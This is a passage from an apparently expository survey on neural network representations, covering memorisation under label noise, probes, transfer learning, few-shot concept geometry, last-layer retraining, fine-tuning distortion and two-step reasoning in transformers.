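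*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) concludes that memorisation is spread across layers, including those that matter for correctly labelled images, which challenges the idea that the last layers do the memorising. Rewinding the final layers to their weights from earlier in training hardly reduced how often the network gave mislabelled training images their wrong labels. The layers that mattered most for these images varied between architectures.

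The two studies measured different outcomes, so both could be right. Rewinding a layer might reduce the effect of memorised labels on new images without removing their effect on the training images. Manifold capacity also shows only where a grouping becomes easy to read, so earlier layers may still have helped to build it.

### Useful features from random labels

Training on entirely random labels can still produce useful early features. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained VGG-16 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then on 25,000 different images. The pretrained network fitted the second set faster than a network trained from scratch, whether the new labels were true or random. Larger weights can speed up training by themselves, so they rescaled the weights to their original overall size before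 the second round of training.

They traced much of the benefit to the images' principal directions, along which small patches of pixels vary most. They proved that the first layer's weights align with these directions on average if the inputs follow a normal distribution centred on zero and the starting weights favour no direction.

The proof relies on symmetry. Reversing the inputs along one principal direction leaves their distribution unchanged, and random labels are independent of the inputs. Training is therefore as likely to produce a given set of weights as the same set with its component along that direction reversed. If wᵢ and wⱼ are a neuron's weights along two different principal directions, then wᵢwⱼ and −wᵢwⱼ have the same average, which must be zero. So the weights are uncorrelated along the principal directions of the data, which makes these the principal directions of the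 weights too.

Real images do not follow a normal distribution, but Maennel and colleagues also found close alignment on CIFAR-10. The alignment occurred with true labels too, perhaps because a 3 × 3 pixel patch reveals little about what the whole photograph shows.

To test whether alignment explains the faster training, they replaced the first-layer filters of a small network with random ones that had the same covariance. The new filters gave almost the same speed-up as the originals, so the benefit did not depend on memorising particular images or labels. They then built filters for three convolutional layers from the images alone. After 100 steps of training on true labels, test accuracy was 40% with these filters and 31% from an ordinary random start. After 1,000 steps, it was 56% and 53%.

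Training on random labels can also slow later learning. With a different initialisation scale and number of random classes, VGG-16 learned the second set more slowly than it did from scratch. Many neurons in its later layers had stopped responding to most images, which left less capacity for the new task. Making the network wider reduced this problem. In both VGG-16 examples, final test accuracy on true labels was lower than after training from scratch, even though training was faster in one of them.

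### A better readout of the same features

A network that has fitted wrong labels may have better features than its answers suggest. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested this by replacing some of the training labels with random ones. When 80% of the labels are replaced in a dataset with ten classes, 72% of all labels are wrong, because one in ten random labels is correct by chance.

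They trained each network until it fitted nearly all its labels or reached 500 epochs. They then built a probe from the same noisy training set. The probe finds the main directions of the activations for each label's images, then assigns a new image to the label whose directions best fit its activations. The table compares each network's test accuracy with that of the probe on its best layer.

| Network and images | Network, 20% noise | Probe, 20% noise | Network, 80% noise | Probe, 80% noise |
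|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 87.4% | 96.9% | 32.1% | 83.4% |
| Convolutional, clothing | 77.7% | 83.6% | 25.6% | 73.9% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 60.5% | 61.9% | 18.3% | 29.3% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 28.4% | 38.0% | 3.4% | 5.0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 67.4% | 67.1% | 20.0% | 43.9% |

Averaging explains how a probe can beat the network with the same labels. Suppose the classes are equally common, m_c is the average representation of true class c, and m is the average over all images. At 80% noise, the average representation of images labelled c is about

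0.2·m_c + 0.8·m.

The second term is the same for every label. With enough images, noise therefore shrinks the differences between the labels' inner products with a new image's representation but does not change their order. A probe that picks the label whose average has the largest inner product ranks the labels as it would with the true class averages. The network's own readout can't average the noise away, because training pushes it to fit every wrong label.

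Learned features account for less of the benefit than the table suggests. Ketha and Ramaswamy chose the best layer by its test accuracy, which favours the probe. The probe also beat the trained network when applied to a network with random weights, except at low noise. Trained features usually did better still, but not for handwritten digits at 80% noise, where the table shows the largest gain. Stopping training early also worked better there, with an accuracy above 90%.

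Probes can also learn part of a task themselves. *Reason to Rote* (2025), which studies memorisation in reasoning tasks, notes that a linear probe could predict the first digit of a sum half the time just by learning to add the first digits of the two numbers.

### Copying the probe into the network

The probe in the table is quadratic, so a linear readout cannot reproduce it. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, designed a linear version. For each class c, it uses a single vector v_c of length 1, which points along the main direction of the activations for images labelled c. It chooses the class with the largest value of

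v_c · φ(x).

The probe has the same form as the network's readout, W φ(x), so Ketha and Ramaswamy could copy the vectors from the last hidden layer into the rows of W and set the biases to zero. The network then gave the same answers as the probe without further training.

They tried this on seven combinations of network and image set, with noise levels from 20% to 80%. In most cases, test accuracy rose immediately and substantially at every epoch in the later part of training. The main exception was ResNet-18, where copying lowered test accuracy, especially at low noise. They show the gains only as curves, and the table above is a poor guide to the size of the gains because it uses the quadratic probe and the best of several layers.

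Where training accuracy was also measured, it typically fell to about the share of labels that were correct, because the new readout had largely stopped reproducing the wrong ones. When the readout was replaced at epoch 40 and training continued on the noisy labels, test accuracy often declined again. In one case it ended lower than it did without the replacement, but each of these experiments was run only once.

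The features also deteriorated during training, though usually less than the network's answers. Accuracy with the quadratic probe rose and peaked with the network's accuracy, then fell less steeply. A standard linear probe, which Ketha and Ramaswamy trained to fit the noisy labels, often followed the network's decline more closely. A low score from a standard probe can therefore mean the probe has memorised noise, even when the features still support better answers.

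### Memorising without a known rule

For modular addition, researchers could remove the Fourier components and examine what was left. For image networks, they instead test whether the representation groups a relabelled image with others from its true class or with others from its assigned class. This test requires knowing which labels are wrong, and it cannot detect memorisation of an unusual but correctly labelled photograph, because the true and assigned classes match. Results from random labels may therefore be of little use for estimating how much a network memorises in ordinary training.

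The evidence is consistent with memorisation depending on both the features and the readout. Suppose an encoder keeps features that separate cats from dogs and adds others that respond strongly to a few mislabelled images. A readout with large weights on the added features can reproduce the wrong labels, but it will make mistakes on new images that activate those features. The class averages hardly change, so a probe based on them can still give good answers. Here the encoder makes memorisation possible, and the readout determines how much it affects the answers.

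This would explain why a new readout often helps, but it cannot be the full explanation. In Stephenson and colleagues' networks, the late layers also became worse at separating the true classes, and a new readout cannot recover information those layers have lost. In ResNet-18, none of the probes that Ketha and Ramaswamy tried on the later layers beat the network itself, while the quadratic probe did much better on early layers. Part of that advantage was present before training, so the advantage reflects the images and the architecture as well as learned features.

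## Reusing learned features on new tasks

If good features make a task easy, features learned on one task should reduce the number of examples needed to learn related tasks. Transfer learning reuses features this way. Typically, an engineer trains a network on a large dataset (pretraining), discards its readout, and fits a new readout for the new task. Researchers can also use transfer to test how useful features are without knowing in advance what the right ones look like.

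### Transfer layer by layer

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) ran an early systematic test of feature reuse in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* They split the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 photographs each, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each half. They copied the first n layers of the A network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on B. As a control, they did the same with the first n layers of the B network, whose features already suited the task.

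Ordinary training on B gave 62.5% accuracy, and copying one or two layers from the A network barely reduced it. Accuracy dropped slightly with three copied layers and more clearly with four to seven. The control also lost accuracy, mainly when the split fell after layer four or five, because neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during joint training and new upper layers could not relearn that arrangement on their own. This effect caused most of the loss when three to five layers were copied from A. With six or seven, the loss came mainly from features that were specific to the classes in A. Without the control, all of the loss would have appeared to come from a lack of generality in the features.

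Transfer worked less well between dissimilar tasks. When A contained man-made objects and B natural ones, copying seven layers reduced accuracy by about 25 percentage points, compared with 8 for the random split. (Gomezjurado's frozen Collatz encoder likewise gave no advantage on greatest common divisors.) Even features from a distant task were better than random ones. With three or more random layers, accuracy was near chance. However, training failed to converge with three random layers, so poorly chosen settings may partly explain that result.

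When the copied layers kept learning, the networks were on average 1.6 percentage points more accurate than networks trained only on B. Control networks that trained for just as long did not improve in the same way, so extra training time does not explain the gain.

The second task in these experiments had plenty of data, so they provide little evidence about how far transfer can reduce the number of examples needed. A side experiment indicates how much room there was for a reduction. When trained from scratch on all 1,000 classes, the same architecture reached 55% accuracy with up to 1,300 images per class and 38% with 250. With 100 images per class, training failed and accuracy stayed at chance.

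### How many examples a shared representation saves

Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, derived a bound on the saving. There are T source tasks with n₁ examples each and a target task with only n₂. Every task t has the form

y = w_t · φ(x) + noise,

where the encoder φ turns d input values into k features and is the same for all tasks, while the readout w_t differs. The learner first fits one encoder and T readouts together, minimising the total squared error. It then freezes the encoder and fits a new readout to the target examples.

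For a linear encoder and noise of variance σ², the expected error on the target task, beyond the unavoidable noise, is at most of order

σ² · (kd/(n₁T) + k/n₂).

This expression leaves out logarithms and a factor for how well the source inputs cover the target inputs. The first term is the error from learning roughly kd encoder weights from all n₁T source examples, and the second is the error from learning k readout weights from the target examples. Learning the target task from scratch gives an error of order σ²·d/n₂.

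Suppose d = 1,000, k = 10, and there are 100 source tasks with 5,000 examples each. The first term is 0.02 and, with 100 target examples, the second is 0.1, for a total of 0.12σ². Reaching the same error from scratch would take about 8,300 target examples, if we ignore constants and logarithms.

The saving depends on strong assumptions. One is that a single shared encoder is exactly right for every task. Another is that the source tasks are diverse enough that their readouts together use all k features about equally. If no source task needs a feature, learning it does not reduce the training loss. Hinton's family-tree network, for example, had no unit for the sex of person 1, so its codes would have been a poor basis for a new task that required this information.

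The diversity assumption also lets the learner benefit from all the source data. Maurer and colleagues had earlier assumed only that the tasks were random draws from some distribution. Under that assumption alone, an error of order 1/T can remain however many examples each source task has.

The linear theorem also requires n₁ to be well above d, which is enough data to learn each source task separately. It therefore applies when a task with little data follows several with plenty, and does not show that a learner can pool many tasks that each have very little data.

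Du and colleagues proved a related bound for networks with one hidden layer and weight decay. The source tasks determine how strongly the representation expresses each feature. Features that were useful for those tasks become large, so a readout with small weights can use them. Canatar and colleagues call this property task-model alignment, and here the earlier tasks produce it. The evidence for networks is weaker because it relies on a comparison of two upper bounds and on the assumption that training finds the best solution. Guaranteeing that it does may require an exponentially wide network.

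### Learning a new class from five images

Image networks can learn some new classes from very few examples. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, took a ResNet-50 trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes and tested it on 1,000 new classes, such as coatis and numbats. They kept the encoder fixed. For each pair of new classes, they averaged its representations of a few training images from each class to get two prototypes, then assigned each test image to the nearer prototype.

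Using the features of a trained ResNet-50, average accuracy was 98.6% with five training images per class and 92.0% with one. With five images, the same method reached only about 56% on the features of an untrained ResNet-50 and 66% on raw pixels, compared with 50% for guessing. The trained and untrained networks had the same architecture and readout, so the difference between them must come from the learned features. But choosing between two classes is much easier than choosing among 1,000, and the new classes came from the same kind of photographs as the old ones.

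Sorscher and colleagues also derived a formula for the error. It depends on the geometry of each class's manifold, or cloud of representations. For test images from class a, when the alternative is class b, the error is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds

SNR = ½ · [s + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m] / √(1/(mD_a) + o_b/m + o_a).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| m | number of training images per class |
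| R_a², R_b² | mean squared distance of each class's points from their centre |
| s | squared distance between the two centres, divided by R_a² |
| D_a | effective number of directions in which class a varies |
| o_a, o_b | overlap: s times each class's variance along the line between the centres, divided by R_a² |

For example, suppose the two classes have equal radii and their centres are one radius apart, so s = 1. Suppose also that 5% of each class's variance lies along the line between the centres, so both overlaps are 0.05. The table gives the predicted error for two values of D_a. The larger value is about what Sorscher and colleagues estimated for a trained network.

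| Training images per class | Error, D_a = 35 | Error, D_a = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 5.7% |
| Unlimited | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The first row is only approximate. In *A geometric theory of few-shot learning*, Kishida reviews the derivation and notes that the short formula omits terms that add at most a few percent to the error when there are about three or more examples.

More dimensions help because a prototype made from a few images is randomly offset from the true centre, and in a space with many dimensions this offset is unlikely to point towards any particular test image. With more training images, the prototypes become accurate and the advantage disappears. The error from overlap remains, because some test images lie towards the other class. A readout that used the shapes of the clouds could reduce this error, but a prototype uses only their centres.

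The term with the two radii makes errors more common for one class than the other. A widely spread class has a less accurate prototype, so its images tend to lie further from that prototype. Given one training image each of two flowers, prairie gentian and plumbago, the method recognised 87% of the prairie gentians but only 44% of the plumbagos, which is worse than guessing.

The formula closely matched the measured errors for individual pairs of classes. It also worked on recordings from the visual cortex of macaques, where prototypes built from five images were 84% accurate, compared with 93% for ResNet-50 on the same artificial pictures. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024) applied the theory to brain scans in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*. They found that the distance between centres accounts for differences in accuracy across human visual cortex,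 while dimension accounts for them across most layers of artificial networks, so the same error can come from different geometry.

Calculating the geometry requires many images of the new classes, so the formula explains why some classes are easy to learn but can't predict which ones will be before those images exist. Low-dimensional features make it easier to separate many familiar classes, but high-dimensional features help with unfamiliar classes when examples are scarce, so compact features aren't always better.

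### Good features with a misleading readout

Features can also fail on a new task because they suit the training data too closely. In the Waterbirds dataset, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but 95% of the training images show the bird against a matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network can do well in training by relying on the background, then fail on images where the background doesn't match the bird.

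In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) asked whether such networks had failed to learn what birds look like. They varied how often the background matched the bird and measured accuracy on the worst group, the combination of bird and background with the highest error rate. They then replaced the test images' backgrounds with plain grey.

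| Matching backgrounds in training | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The networks recognised birds almost equally well without the misleading background. Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that the encoder had learned features of both the bird and the background, but the last layer had given the background too much weight. In their main experiments, they replaced that layer with one fitted to a small set of images in which all four groups were equally common. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each group was in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the background no longer helped with typical images.

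These networks started from ImageNet weights, so the bird features may have come from pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with an easy digit above a harder picture. Even when a network relied so heavily on the digit that its worst-group accuracy was 0%, a new readout could often recover the class from the harder picture. The new readout failed when the digit always agreed with the label and the harder picture was a photograph of a car or a truck.

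Retraining only the last layer also has a limited effect on which features a network relies on. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify images by texture, whereas people use shape. When texture and shape conflicted, a standard ResNet-50 classified by shape 21% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81%.

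Last-layer retraining can help even when the new data have not been deliberately balanced. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that it helped mainly because the retraining data were better balanced between groups than the original training set, which corrected the readout's weights. The benefit disappeared when the fresh images had the same balance as the original set. They had first suspected that fresh images helped because the features of the training images had collapsed onto their class averages, which the common groups dominate, but they found little sign of this after a normal amount of training.

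Last-layer retraining is also less reliable on more realistic data. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert tested it on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) and found that it could improve accuracy on the worst-performing groups but remained susceptible to misleading cues.

### How fine-tuning can damage features

Fine-tuning continues to train the whole pretrained network on the new task, rather than fitting only a new readout. It usually gives better results on images like those in the new training set. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods on ten image tasks that also had a second test set with a different kind of image, such as sketches instead of photographs.

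| Method | Similar test images | Different test images |
|---|---|---|
| New readout only | 83% | 66% |
| Fine-tuning | 85% | 59% |

Their explanation is that fine-tuning changes features only in the directions that appear in the new training data. A model with two inputs and one feature shows how this does harm. The model predicts v·(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), and the right answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining has produced the ideal feature, b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the readout v only needs to become 2. The new training data contain a single example, x = (1, 0), with the answer 2.

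Fitting only the readout gives v = 2, which is right for every input. Suppose instead that fine-tuning starts from v = 0 and changes all three weights by gradient descent in very small steps. Because x₂ is zero in the training example, b₂ never changes. The other two weights grow together, keeping b₁² − v² equal to 1, until v·b₁ = 2, at v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60. The prediction is then 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which fits the training example but is wrong whenever x₂ is not zero. Stopping early would not help, since v never rises above 1.25.

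The example also suggests a remedy, which is to fit the readout alone before fine-tuning. This brings v to 2 and the error to zero, so fine-tuning then leaves the feature unchanged. On the ten real tasks, this method was 1 percentage point better than ordinary fine-tuning on similar images and 10 points better on different ones. The features also changed 10 to 100 times less than with ordinary fine-tuning, as the explanation predicts.

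Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues proved their result for two-layer linear networks, assuming that the pretrained features are good and the test inputs vary in directions missing from the training data. Fine-tuning did better than training only a new readout when the pretrained features were poorer or the two test sets were very similar. This is consistent with the gains Yosinski and colleagues found, because they trained and tested on images from the same collection.

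### Predicting poor transfer from geometry

An engineer choosing between pretrained networks wants to know which will transfer well before trying them on a new task. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, looked for signs of poor transfer in the original training classes. They trained several architectures on CIFAR-10 with many different settings. All the networks fitted over 99% of the training images and reached 88% to 95% test accuracy. They then froze the encoders and fitted new readouts for the 100 new classes in CIFAR-100.

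Networks with similar accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed widely in how well they transferred to new tasks, and two geometric measures predicted this better than accuracy did. One was the effective dimension of each class's manifold. The other, called utility, lies between 0 and 1 and falls when a network compresses the variation within classes inefficiently. Networks with low values of both tended to transfer poorly. The researchers suggest that these networks rely on a small set of features specialised for the original classes. The link between low dimension and poor transfer agrees with the few-shot formula, in which high dimension helps, although the new readouts here had full training sets.

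High-dimensional manifolds are useful only in networks that have already learned the original task. Untrained networks also have them, but their features generalise poorly.

The researchers then tested the rule on ImageNet networks from a public library that offers two sets of weights for each architecture, an older set and a newer one with higher ImageNet accuracy. For 14 architectures, both measures favoured the same set of weights. Applying the rule to these architectures on nine new image tasks gave 126 predictions, of which 92 (73%) were right. Choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy would have been right in about 40 of the 126 cases.

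This test is less demanding than it seems, because the measures favoured the older weights for 13 of the 14 architectures. Always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 cases (67%), and the rule's advantage over that comes from the one remaining architecture. For the two largest vision transformers, the rule was right in only 5 of 18 cases. When the classes stayed the same but the images were blurred or noisy, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. The controlled CIFAR-10 experiments are therefore better evidence for the link than the library of public models. None of the experiments changed the geometry directly to see whether transfer improved.

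### Circles and two-step questions in language models

Some features found in small arithmetic networks, such as Fourier features for numbers, have counterparts in language models. *Capsule Lens* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues that found circular features for days of the week and months of the year. A circle suits these concepts because they wrap around, like the numbers in modular addition. But as with the Clock and Pizza algorithms, the circle alone is not enough to tell how a model uses it.

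A harder test is whether a model can apply a learned procedure to new facts. Someone who knows that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964 can work out when Barack's wife was born. Language models often fail at such two-step questions unless they write down the intermediate answer. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied these questions in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, using a transformer that applies the same weights at different depths. They trained it on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. The training set included every individual fact, but its two-step questions used only about 95% of them. The test questions used the other 5%.

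The network fitted its training set after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000, its middle layers began to contain the correct intermediate entity for the test questions, such as Michelle in the example. It then learned to use this entity to find the final answer, and its performance stabilised after a million steps. Before it generalised, the network already answered the two-step questions in its training set the same way. He and colleagues therefore describe grokking here as gradually connecting stored facts to an existing circuit. When they added training questions that used the remaining facts in both positions, the network reached the same solution within 300,000 steps.

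The network sometimes generalised late without this circuit. When the extra questions used the remaining facts only in the second step, test accuracy still rose late, but the intermediate entity did not appear in the middle layers. He and colleagues call this fake grokking.

They then taught the networks 2,000 new facts, along with some old facts and two-step questions about the old facts. If a network with the circuit had learned a general procedure, it should have been able to combine the new facts immediately.

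| Position of the new fact | Network with the circuit |
|---|---|
| First step | Often finds the intermediate entity and completes the answer at once |
| Second step | Finds the intermediate entity but fails to give the final answer |

Networks with fake grokking memorised the new facts but could not combine them with old ones, so the circuit was useful, but only half of it transferred. One likely reason is that the network learned each new fact with the entity's name as input, but in the second step the entity appears as a vector the network has computed, and nothing in the new training data connects the fact to that vector.

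Modular addition does not test whether a network can handle a new symbol, because nearly every number in a hidden cell also appears elsewhere in the training set. However, He and colleagues studied only transformers that share weights across layers. Standard transformers, which have separate weights in each layer, do even worse on this kind of two-step question.

### The same answers from disordered features

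A more general objection is that a network can perform well without well-organised features. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) criticises the belief that representations improve as networks get larger and more accurate. It proposes that gradient descent tends to produce fractured entangled representations. These are fractured because the network handles one concept with several separate, partly redundant pieces, and entangled because functions that should be independent affect each other.

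A network might add even numbers with one circuit and odd numbers with another. It could answer every question correctly, just like a network that uses a single circuit for both, but the two networks would learn differently. In the first network, further training on even numbers would improve only the even-number circuit, and a change meant for one circuit might disrupt the other if they shared neurons.

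*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) accepts the hypothesis and restates it in causal terms. Two representations can be equivalent on ordinary data but respond differently when someone intervenes on one of the underlying causes. On this view, test accuracy cannot show whether a representation is fractured, even with unlimited ordinary data. A researcher would have to change one factor at a time and check whether the network's behaviour changes accordingly.

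The transfer experiments are partial evidence that fracturing has not ruined the features of image networks, since five photographs were enough to learn a new animal and a new readout recovered bird features from a network that relied on backgrounds. But those tests used only the last layer before the readout, and *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* criticises research on representations for concentrating on final-layer features. A final layer can be easy to read even if the computation behind it is duplicated or tangled.

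Other results fit the hypothesis better. The networks trained by He and colleagues could use a new fact in the first step of a question but not in the second. We would expect this if a network stores or retrieves the same knowledge separately for each purpose. In the experiments by Yosinski and colleagues, the middle layers depended on neighbouring layers in ways that new layers could not relearn. Neither study was designed to measure fracturing, and both results have other possible explanations.

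It is also unclear how common the problem is. The networks that learned modular addition had a few clean frequencies and a matching readout, so gradient descent can produce orderly features on at least some tasks. For larger models, *Capsule Lens* notes that researchers still lack a method for tracking how training changes the geometry of representations, and that claims about these changes rest mostly on hypotheses without enough evidence.
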